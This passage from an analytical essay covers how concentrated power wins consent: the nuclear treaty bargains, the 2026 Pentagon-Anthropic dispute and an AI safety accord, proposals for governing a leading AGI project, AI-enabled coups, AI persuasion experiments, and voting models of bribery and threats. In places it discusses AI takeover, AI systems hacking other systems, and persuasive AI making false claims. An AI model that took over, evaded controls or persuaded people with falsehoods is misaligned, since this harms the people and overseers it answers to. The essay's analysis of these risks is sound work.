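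India attacked the treaty as discriminatory and never joined, and Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. Nearly every other country eventually joined, including France and China in 1992. The treaty gave the five nuclear powers a formal statement by other countries that they could keep the weapons they already had. Augustus and Frederick III had wanted the same kind of statement about the power they already held. The treaty's statement is weaker than the one Frederick's subjects made, because the five also promised to work towards giving up their weapons.

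### Why so many states signed

For most governments the treaty was a good bargain. A country that could not afford a bomb, or did not want one, lost little by promising not to build one, and it gained some assurance that its neighbours would not either. But states varied greatly in how much they gave up by making this promise, and the political scientist Daniel Verdier based a model on this difference in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008).

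A simplified version uses three quantities: *c* is what a state loses by complying, *b* is the benefit the treaty gives every member, and *s* is the most the great powers are willing to pay for one more member. If *c* is below *b*, the state will join on the ordinary terms, and the great powers would waste money by offering more. If *c* is between *b* and *b + s*, the treaty alone is not enough, but a separate deal can make up the difference. If *c* is higher still, no payment the great powers are willing to make will persuade the state to join, so they leave it outside and punish it.

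Ireland, which had campaigned since the late 1950s for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, plainly had little to lose by forgoing them. Ukraine had more to lose, because it had Soviet warheads on its territory when it became independent in 1991. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for reactor fuel, money and written assurances about its borders. India, Israel and Pakistan had dangerous enemies and strong reasons to want a bomb whatever anyone offered.

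The model explains why one treaty could produce such different kinds of consent. Ireland was persuaded of the treaty's value before anyone asked it to sign, while inducements did much to win Ukraine's consent. But the United States and Russia also put heavy pressure on Ukraine, and inducement is hard to separate from pressure when the same governments offer money and threaten isolation. States outside the treaty have been punished much less consistently than the model suggests. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their tests in 1998 but largely lifted them within a few years, and it has hardly punished Israel. Friendship with a great power evidently matters as well as the burden of compliance.

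Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the great powers can coerce a few states only if most of the others comply willingly, because coercion takes a lot of resources.

Suppose that forty states could build a bomb and that the great powers have the money and attention to punish only four at a time. If four states hold out, each is sure to be punished, and some will probably give in. If sixteen hold out, each has only a one-in-four chance of punishment, and a wavering government may decide to join them, which lowers the chance further. The threats therefore become weaker as more states hold out. They are also weaker if the great powers don't act together, because a state that can turn to one superpower for protection has less to fear from the other.

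This helps explain why so much agreement can exist alongside quite a lot of coercion. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but six decades later there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and the expense of a bomb also held governments back, and many members would never have built one anyway. But because those members joined willingly, the great powers could concentrate on harder cases. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States put South Korea's alliance and loans in doubt to press it to ratify the treaty and drop a secret weapons programme.

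Many signatures are therefore decent evidence that most members found the terms acceptable, but little evidence about any particular member. The willing majority also did not consent to everything the great powers later did to the minority.

### Making the treaty permanent

The treaty was to run for twenty-five years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. They met to decide in New York in the spring of 1995. The treaty's five nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Many states without nuclear weapons preferred fixed periods, because the prospect of a renewal vote gave them some leverage over the five, who had promised to negotiate on disarmament and still had tens of thousands of warheads between them. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed a series of twenty-five-year extensions.

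Canada collected more than a hundred signatures for an indefinite extension, well over the majority it needed. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, then put together a package. Members agreed to review the treaty more thoroughly every five years and adopted a list of aims that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. A separate resolution, which the Arab states wanted, called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. Several governments, including Malaysia's, objected immediately afterwards.

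People still disagree about how much pressure the United States used. It campaigned for more than a year, often bypassing delegates in New York and lobbying their governments directly. Venezuela's chief delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat, had argued for a limited extension and resigned when his government changed sides. Mexico, long one of the sharpest critics of the nuclear powers, was receiving a US-led financial rescue at the time. Critics concluded that poorer countries had given way because they could not risk offending Washington.

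Michal Onderco gives more weight to persuasion and brokerage in *Networked Nonproliferation* (2021). On his account, the Americans relied on other governments to find terms that doubters could accept. South Africa was especially useful because it had recently dismantled its own bombs and had influence with the non-aligned states. Its delegation favoured an indefinite extension and proposed the principles that became part of the package.

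Both accounts are probably right about different governments. A delegate from a country that depended on American loans would have known, even without a threat, that refusing might put those loans at risk. But the majority was large, and many of its members, including most of Europe, already wanted the treaty to last. If a few governments did give way under pressure, their votes probably did not change the outcome, unlike those of the two Pakistani senators in 2024. The governments' votes may have mattered more for appearances, since a narrow win over the open opposition of Mexico and Indonesia would have weakened the treaty.

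The delegates also argued about whether any vote should be secret. The Western states wanted an open vote, so that governments could see which of their friends had kept their word. Under Dhanapala's solution nobody had to vote, which spared governments a public choice but left no record of how many would have refused if they could have done so safely.

The extension weakened the position of the states without weapons, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. Any member may still withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a right the Danish estates did not keep in 1661. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But for most members, leaving would be a poor way to pressure the five, because it would alarm their neighbours and invite the punishment that North Korea received.

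Many have complained instead. The test ban members promised in 1995 opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, and the Middle East has no nuclear-free zone. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

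## Advanced AI: early bargains and proposals for central control

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. A government that wants to use one of these AI systems therefore usually has to agree terms with the company that made it. In 2026 the United States government issued an ultimatum to one AI company and later signed a voluntary accord with six. No ruler is known to have used advanced AI to win a whole country's consent to concentrated power. Predictions about this depend on arguments about what AI might become able to do and on early experiments in persuasion.

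### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for defence work always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude. The Department of Defense gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million with the limits in place.

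In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind. The wording mattered because a company that agrees to all lawful uses also agrees in advance to any use the government later makes lawful.

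On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, and would bar it from working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable, but either would have hurt Anthropic if it refused.

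Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

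The department was free to buy AI from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. If Hegseth had only threatened not to renew the contract, he would have been withholding a benefit that Anthropic had no right to. But he also threatened the company's business with other customers, which the court later held he had no authority to do, and that threat was coercive on either baseline.

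Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. The worry is reasonable, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives and a commander cannot ask a supplier for permission during a battle. Michael said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the limits themselves. A supplier's terms also give it little power over a customer who can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

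### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two procurement laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also noted that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it.

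The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company had built restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that it would add more. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply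 chain risk* quotes her denial that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covered.

Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it may not enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, arguing that companies cannot keep their safety commitments if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s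 Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The judges disagree about whether the punishment was lawful, but there is little doubt that Anthropic's refusal prompted it. Even in the April order, which went against the company, the court named that refusal as the impetus for the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

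The threat did not get Anthropic to agree, but it may have influenced other companies. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company that signs after seeing a competitor punished may be frightened or may just want the business, and outsiders can't tell which from the signature alone. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, so at least some people at rival companies disliked what had happened.

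### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies promised four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company will monitor what its models can do and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor will check it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on standards,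 and they said it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also notes that AI companies already test their own models and publish safety assessments, so the accord's main additions are the outside auditor and the board committee.

No threat like Hegseth's is publicly known in connection with the accord. The companies had reasons to stay on good terms with the administration, especially Anthropic, which was still in court against the Pentagon. But the terms were mild, so the companies probably needed little pressure to sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly called the accord "a significant positive step".

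The accord also gave the president very little power. It concerns how companies control their own models, and none of its four layers limits or extends what the government may do with AI. The same day, Trump issued an executive order giving officials sixty days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". Seven weeks after their shared signing ceremony, the government and Anthropic were still fighting their dispute in court.

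### How an AI project might become a government

A larger bargain might follow if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and its recommendations as weakly held.

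The argument starts from the premise that somebody must decide what an AGI should do when its instructions are unclear, and that by default the project's governing board will. This assumes that developers can make the system follow the board's wishes. If they cannot, the danger is that the AI itself takes over.

The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AGI does the research that produces better AI until the project has superintelligence. Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It calls these possibilities speculative.

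Whether the project would get that far depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and whether the project needs anyone else's help. In a deliberately simple illustration, suppose that the leader is *L* months ahead and that the capability of everyone's systems doubles every *d* months. The leader's advantage is then

$$2^{L/d}$$

If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead has systems about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as capable. But if progress stalls soon afterwards, the rivals catch up within six months. They may catch up sooner if they can steal the leader's models or refuse to supply chips that it needs.

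Other governments would also have to fail to stop the project in time. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to avoid being stopped, because its own government can watch it and take it over, or threaten to. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was a small example, though Anthropic held out and a court then protected the company. A single government's project would face only foreign opposition. A consortium of allied governments would be even harder to stop, especially if it included every country in the AI chip supply chain.

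All these conditions are uncertain, and Forethought claims only that the evidence does not rule them out. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as bottlenecks slowing progress or competitors quickly catching up. In early 2026 no AI company had anything like the lead the argument requires, since Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had plenty of alternatives. That could change if one company automated its research well before the others.

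### Temporary rules for a permanent power

If the first AGI project might become a government, Forethought prefers that several elected governments run it together, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to surrender much power to a global assembly. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

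It also argues that most of the gain from wider representation comes from avoiding one-man rule. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, and expanding the coalition to represent all eight billion multiplies that number by less than a hundred. People in excluded countries might well disagree, since the coalition would hold concentrated power over them and they would have no vote in it.

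Within the coalition, each country would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes. Without the weights, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixing the shares would stop a country from gaining power by rapidly increasing its population, which Forethought thinks digital citizens or artificial wombs could make possible. Forethought accepts that fixed shares might eventually become badly out of proportion.

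Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years. By then, people would have had more time, and the help of advanced AI, to design something better. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The founding agreements of 1964 gave the United States a majority of the votes, and permanent agreements in 1971 reduced the US share.

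When the Americans renegotiated Intelsat, they still needed other countries to build ground stations and buy the service. A successful AGI project might not need anyone else. Its stronger members could then keep the interim rules, much as Pétain kept his powers without ever asking the nation to ratify his constitution. A renegotiation date is worth more if the weaker members will still control something the project depends on when that date arrives.

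Countries outside the project would receive major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Forethought expects that without these, a frightened government might steal the models, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the project's data centres. The benefits would be an inducement, but the assurances are harder to classify because they promise outsiders only the sovereignty they are already entitled to. They are also hard to make credible, since weaker countries would have to trust the project just as it became able to break its word safely. Forethought does not explain how to make them credible.

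### What other countries could demand first

Forethought mentions that countries outside a leading project could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, to get access to the project's models. This gives several middle powers some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea makes much of the memory used with them, and Japan supplies specialised chemicals and equipment. These countries could demand votes in the project, copies of its models, a share of its income or a part in its security arrangements.

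The makers of chip equipment would have to bargain early, because they could lose their leverage without agreeing to anything. Chips already in American data centres would keep working after an embargo, and a project with very capable AI might learn to make the missing parts itself. By contrast, the countries without nuclear weapons lost some of their leverage by agreement in 1995, when they gave up the chance to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire.

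Using this leverage would also be risky. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on the United States for their defence. In 2023, the Dutch and Japanese restricted exports of chip equipment at Washington's urging, in a move aimed at China. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) argues that middle powers cannot, on their own, win an AI race or stop a superpower by pressure. That seems right for a single country, but several acting together could do much more damage to the supply chain. The United States might respond by offering one of them a place in the project and excluding the rest.

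### A treaty with consequences for outsiders

Another kind of proposal would stop the race instead of choosing who should win it. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it soon, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, track advanced chips and ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

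The draft would put pressure on countries that do not sign. Members could impose sanctions on any state if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could sabotage its work or destroy its facilities by military force. The drafters justify this as self-defence because they believe superintelligence anywhere would threaten everybody.

Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war merely for refusing to join. Under this draft, a country that refuses to sign but builds nothing dangerous has no reason to expect an attack. A country that wants to build superintelligence would face the same threat whether it signed or not, so other governments would learn little from its signature about whether it accepted the rules. Like Baruch's plan, the draft depends on the leading powers accepting inspection and restraint themselves, which neither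 the United States nor China has agreed to do.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove much of a ruler's dependence on his subjects, which La Boétie saw as every tyrant's weakness. If AI systems loyal to the ruler could do the work of soldiers and officials, he would not need people who might refuse his orders.

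If AI could run a ruler's army and economy, the people asked to consent to his power would lose much of their leverage. A parliament can bargain with a general because his officers may hesitate to obey without its approval, and a city can resist him by going on strike. Neither threat works well against a ruler who doesn't need human officers or workers.

The ruler would also have less reason to ask for consent, since machines would obey him without the reassurance that officials get from a vote. Foreign recognition would matter less to a country that hardly needed to trade. He might still want a vote to implicate his opponents or discourage a revolt, but he could do without one. Fewer coerced votes in future could therefore be a bad sign, because it might mean that rulers no longer need them.

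AI would probably remove a ruler's dependence on people only gradually. People must still make the chips, run the data centres and train the models, so a few engineers and executives might gain the leverage that many soldiers and clerks had lost. Early systems will also make mistakes that people need to correct. A ruler might therefore seek consent most eagerly during the transition, when he still needs people's cooperation but can see that he soon will not.

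The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow involve surveillance and killing, which governments have needed many willing people to carry out. The appeals court accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might build a model that would not perform tasks the military wanted. When AI replaces a soldier, whoever trains the model largely decides which orders it will refuse. If a government could change which orders the model refuses at will, it would have removed one of the last people able to refuse them.

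### What the persuasion experiments measured

AI could also help a ruler win agreement by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing leading AI models with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI, and then rated it again. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

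The human persuaders included a representative sample of the British public and the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament. Another group consisted of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. The last group were professional fundraisers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

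| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI also did better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

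The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It sent about 294 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness.

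False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell whether their partner was making things up. They therefore had little ability to tell persuasion from manipulation in these conversations.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

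The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments in September 2026, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading might not matter to a ruler who needs consent only on the day of a vote, because he could time the conversations to end just before it.

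The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies with a stranger, not people deciding whether to give up a right to choose their government. Changing their minds cost them at most a pound. People may hold firmer views about who should rule them, and many would not spend 14 minutes reading a government chatbot's arguments. A real campaign would also have opponents, who might use AI too. The results show that AI can be more persuasive than skilled humans in a text conversation, but they do not measure how many votes it could win for a ruler.

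Control over which systems people can use might matter more than how persuasive any one system is. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies that supply persuasive AI could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that could dictate that choice would have an advantage like the one Louis-Napoleon got from controlling the ballot papers in 1851.

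## How threats and persuasion produce agreement

Many people who agreed to concentrated power expected to lose by it. The Centre Party's leaders had warned against Nazi rule only weeks before they voted for the Enabling Act. Fear and promises explain part of this, but another reason is that one vote among hundreds rarely changes the outcome. A member who thinks a bill will pass anyway gives up very little by voting for it, so a small threat or bribe may be enough to win his vote. If all his colleagues think the same way, the group can unanimously pass a bill that every member opposes.

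### Buying a committee for three pennies

In *Bribing Voters* (2004), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and cover it with houses, but needs two of the three to agree. Each neighbour would lose 100 if the sale went through, so left to themselves, they would all vote no.

The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus 100 if his yes turns out to be pivotal. One neighbour's position is then as follows:

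| Other neighbours voting yes | Result if he votes no | Result if he votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 0 | 0.01 (he loses 100 and receives 100.01) |
| Both | −100 | −99.99 |

Each of the three neighbours is a penny better off voting yes whatever the others do, so the sale passes unanimously. It needs only two votes, so no single vote is pivotal, and the developer owes three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours 300. In the first version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) left out the pennies and had the developer pay only for pivotal votes. The developer then pays nothing, but a neighbour whose vote is not pivotal has no reason to prefer yes to no.

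The scheme works on a committee of any size, under any rule short of unanimity. If the sale needed all three votes, every yes would be pivotal and the developer would have to compensate everyone in full. She would also have to pay a single owner in full, so a committee can be much cheaper to corrupt than one person.

The neighbours can't solve this by talking to one another, because each still gains a penny by breaking a promise to vote no. They need a contract with penalties, or something like a political party that can discipline its members. Dal Bó also shows that a committee can protect itself somewhat if it can switch to a unanimity rule before the vote, since the developer must then pay at least one member in full. Governments have tended to change the rules to make approval easier. In 1933 the Reichstag's majority let absent deputies count as present, and El Salvador's Assembly dropped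 the requirement that a second legislature ratify constitutional amendments.

The key condition in the published version, Dal Bó (2007), is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others. She must also keep her word, which is a problem for a would-be dictator because once he had abolished the constitution, no court could make him compensate a deputy for its loss. None of the rulers in the earlier cases is known to have made such an offer.

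Simpler bribes can exploit the same weakness. In *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024), the buyer can promise only a fixed sum for each yes. In the paper's example, two of three members must agree, and each would lose an amount between 0 and 1 that the others do not know. To be certain of winning with two bribes, the buyer must offer each bribed member 1, the most he could lose, which costs 2 in total.

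Bribing all three is cheaper. Suppose that members accept if their loss is below some level *v*. Each is then pivotal with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*), so a member whose loss is exactly *v* expects to lose 2*v*²(1 − *v*) by voting yes. This is never more than 8/27, so a bribe slightly above that is enough for each member, and three bribes cost about 0.89 in total. The third bribe makes the other two votes less likely to matter, so those members accept smaller bribes. When members vote simultaneously, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many members as the rule requires, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. The more widely members' possible losses vary, the more of them it pays to bribe, and with enough variation the buyer bribes everyone even in a large committee. This may be one reason why rulers collect more votes than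 they need, as Hitler did when he got 444 votes and needed only 359.

### A worked example of a threat

In this invented example, nine members of a parliament vote on a bill that would give a ruler concentrated power, and the bill needs six votes to pass. Each member loses *L* = 100 if it passes. The ruler has threatened to punish everyone who votes no, and each of them would then lose a further *c* = 5, but he can punish them only if the bill passes.

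Consider one member. Let *q* be the chance that the bill passes without his vote, and *p* the chance that he is pivotal because exactly five of the others vote yes. If he votes yes, the bill passes with probability *q* + *p*, and his expected loss is *L*(*q* + *p*). If he votes no, his expected loss is (*L* + *c*)*q*. Voting yes is better when

$$L(q+p) < (L+c)q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{q}{p} > \frac{L}{c} = 20$$

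The result depends on what he expects of his colleagues. Suppose that each of the other eight votes yes with the same probability, independently of the rest:

| Chance that each colleague votes yes | q | p | q/p | His better vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.797 | 0.147 | about 5 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.962 | 0.033 | about 29 | Yes |

The bill and the threat are the same in both rows. He changes his vote only because he is slightly more pessimistic about the others, and he switches when the probability reaches about 0.88.

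Members' expectations of each other can sustain either unanimous agreement or unanimous refusal. If everyone expects a unanimous yes, a member who votes no loses 105 instead of 100, so nobody wants to vote no alone. If everyone expects a unanimous no, a lone yes neither passes the bill nor protects the member who casts it, since a ruler whose bill has failed cannot punish anyone. If that yes vote also has a small downside, such as having to explain it to angry constituents, every member strictly prefers to vote no. Unanimous refusal is then stable as well, and it leaves each member 100 better off than unanimous agreement.

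Talk can help here, although it was useless against the developer. A member who believes that his colleagues will refuse has no reason to break his own promise to refuse. But it is hard to get everyone to believe this, and a chairman who calls for a united yes, as Kaas did, leads members to expect that their colleagues will agree. The example quantifies what Ermakoff calls alignment. It also shows why a successful threat can leave so little evidence. If all nine give in, the ruler punishes nobody, and the record shows nine votes in favour.

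A ruler who already controls the police may be able to punish refusers even if the bill fails. Unanimous refusal is then no longer stable, because each member could avoid the penalty by voting yes without changing the result. The bill can still fail with five members voting yes and four voting no, since each of the four would give up 100 to save 5 by switching. Hitler was in roughly this position in March 1933, because the February decree already let him arrest people without trial.

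### What persuasion adds to a threat

The ruler doesn't need to frighten everyone if he can win over a few members honestly. Suppose four of a member's eight colleagues sincerely support the bill and are certain to vote for it, while each of the other four votes yes with probability 0.8. The ratio *q/p* is then 38, and the member gives in. The same threat failed without the four supporters. With only three, the ratio would be about 18 and the member would still resist. A persuasive campaign that falls just short of a majority can therefore make a weak threat work on the rest.

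Persuasion can also reduce *L*, the difference between what members expect if the bill passes and what they expect if it fails. If a promise or an argument brings *L* down from 100 to 20, the ratio has to exceed only 4, and the member gives in even when he puts each colleague's chance of voting yes at 0.8. Hitler's assurances to the Centre reduced *L* by making the Act look less dangerous, and the army's plan to land near Paris in 1958 reduced it by making refusal look worse. A lie about the bill, a sound argument for it and a threat of civil war can all have the same effect on a frightened deputy.

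### Secret ballots, roll calls and pledges

With a secret ballot the ruler cannot tell whom to punish, so a member who dislikes the bill should vote no whenever his vote might matter. The ruler could threaten to punish all nine members unless the vote is unanimous. In the example, this works only if members think each colleague has more than about a 0.91 chance of voting yes. It fails if one member is sure to refuse, because the others will then be punished however they vote. Secrecy also protects the three neighbours. If the developer can see only the result, she has to compensate two of them in full, which costs about 200.

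But secrecy also hides members' votes from the people they represent. In the example, suppose that a member who votes yes loses at least 5 in standing with his own voters. He will then vote no, whatever he expects his colleagues to do, because the ruler's threat never exposes him to a loss of more than 5. That may describe many of the Social Democrats of 1933. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret unless pressure from constituents is both strong and well informed. This favours secrecy in general elections and often openness in legislatures. The rule is uncomfortable for a parliament under threat, because open votes help whoever is making the threats as well as the voters.

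The result also depends on the nine members voting simultaneously, so that none of them knew whether his vote would decide the outcome. If they voted aloud, one at a time, the member about to cast the sixth yes would know that he could stop the bill and would refuse, so the bill could never get more than five yes votes. Members who foresaw this would refuse from the start, because voting yes would hurt them without passing the bill.

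That reasoning requires each member to be certain that the later ones will hold firm. Declaring one after another had the opposite effect among the French nobles of August 1789. In Louis-Sidois and Musolff's model, where members are unsure of one another's losses, sequential voting makes a small committee more expensive to buy and a large one cheaper. A roll call may therefore help a cabinet resist but make a parliament easier to buy.

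Pledges to refuse are the best protection in the example, provided that the others believe them:

| Members certain to vote no | Chance of a yes from each other member at which giving in starts to pay |
|---|---|
| None | about 88% |
| One | about 95% |
| Two | about 99% |
| Three | Never |

With three certain refusers, the bill needs all six remaining votes, so none of the six can tell himself that it will pass without him. At 0.9, even one refuser is enough to turn the others from giving in to resisting. In 1933 everyone could foresee that the Social Democrats would vote no, but they had only 94 votes, and stopping the Enabling Act would have taken 180.

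The example assumes that all members stand to lose the same amount and decide independently. Members of real parties often vote together, which can greatly change how likely a vote is to be pivotal. The example also leaves out honour and the hope of a job as motives. Finally, it assumes that the ruler will spare those who vote yes, but the Centre's deputies voted yes and had still lost their party by July. If members doubt that they will be spared, the threat weakens, because a yes vote may not protect them.

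### Thresholds and hidden opinions

People differ in how many others must act before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the proportion of a group they would have to see join before joining themselves. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes and voting.

In a hypothetical crowd of a hundred people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and each new rioter brings in the next until all hundred are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows.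 The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a hundred radicals and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens.

More generally, if *r(t)* is the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and *F(x)* is the proportion whose thresholds are at or below *x*, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

The process stops when the proportion who have joined equals the proportion willing to act once that many have joined. Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from such outcomes, and this applies to assemblies that gave in as well as to crowds. A parliament that surrendered almost unanimously may have been one or two early refusals away from a serious revolt. However, small gaps in the thresholds may matter less in practice than in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less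 sensitive to such gaps, presumably because somebody occasionally acts before reaching their threshold.

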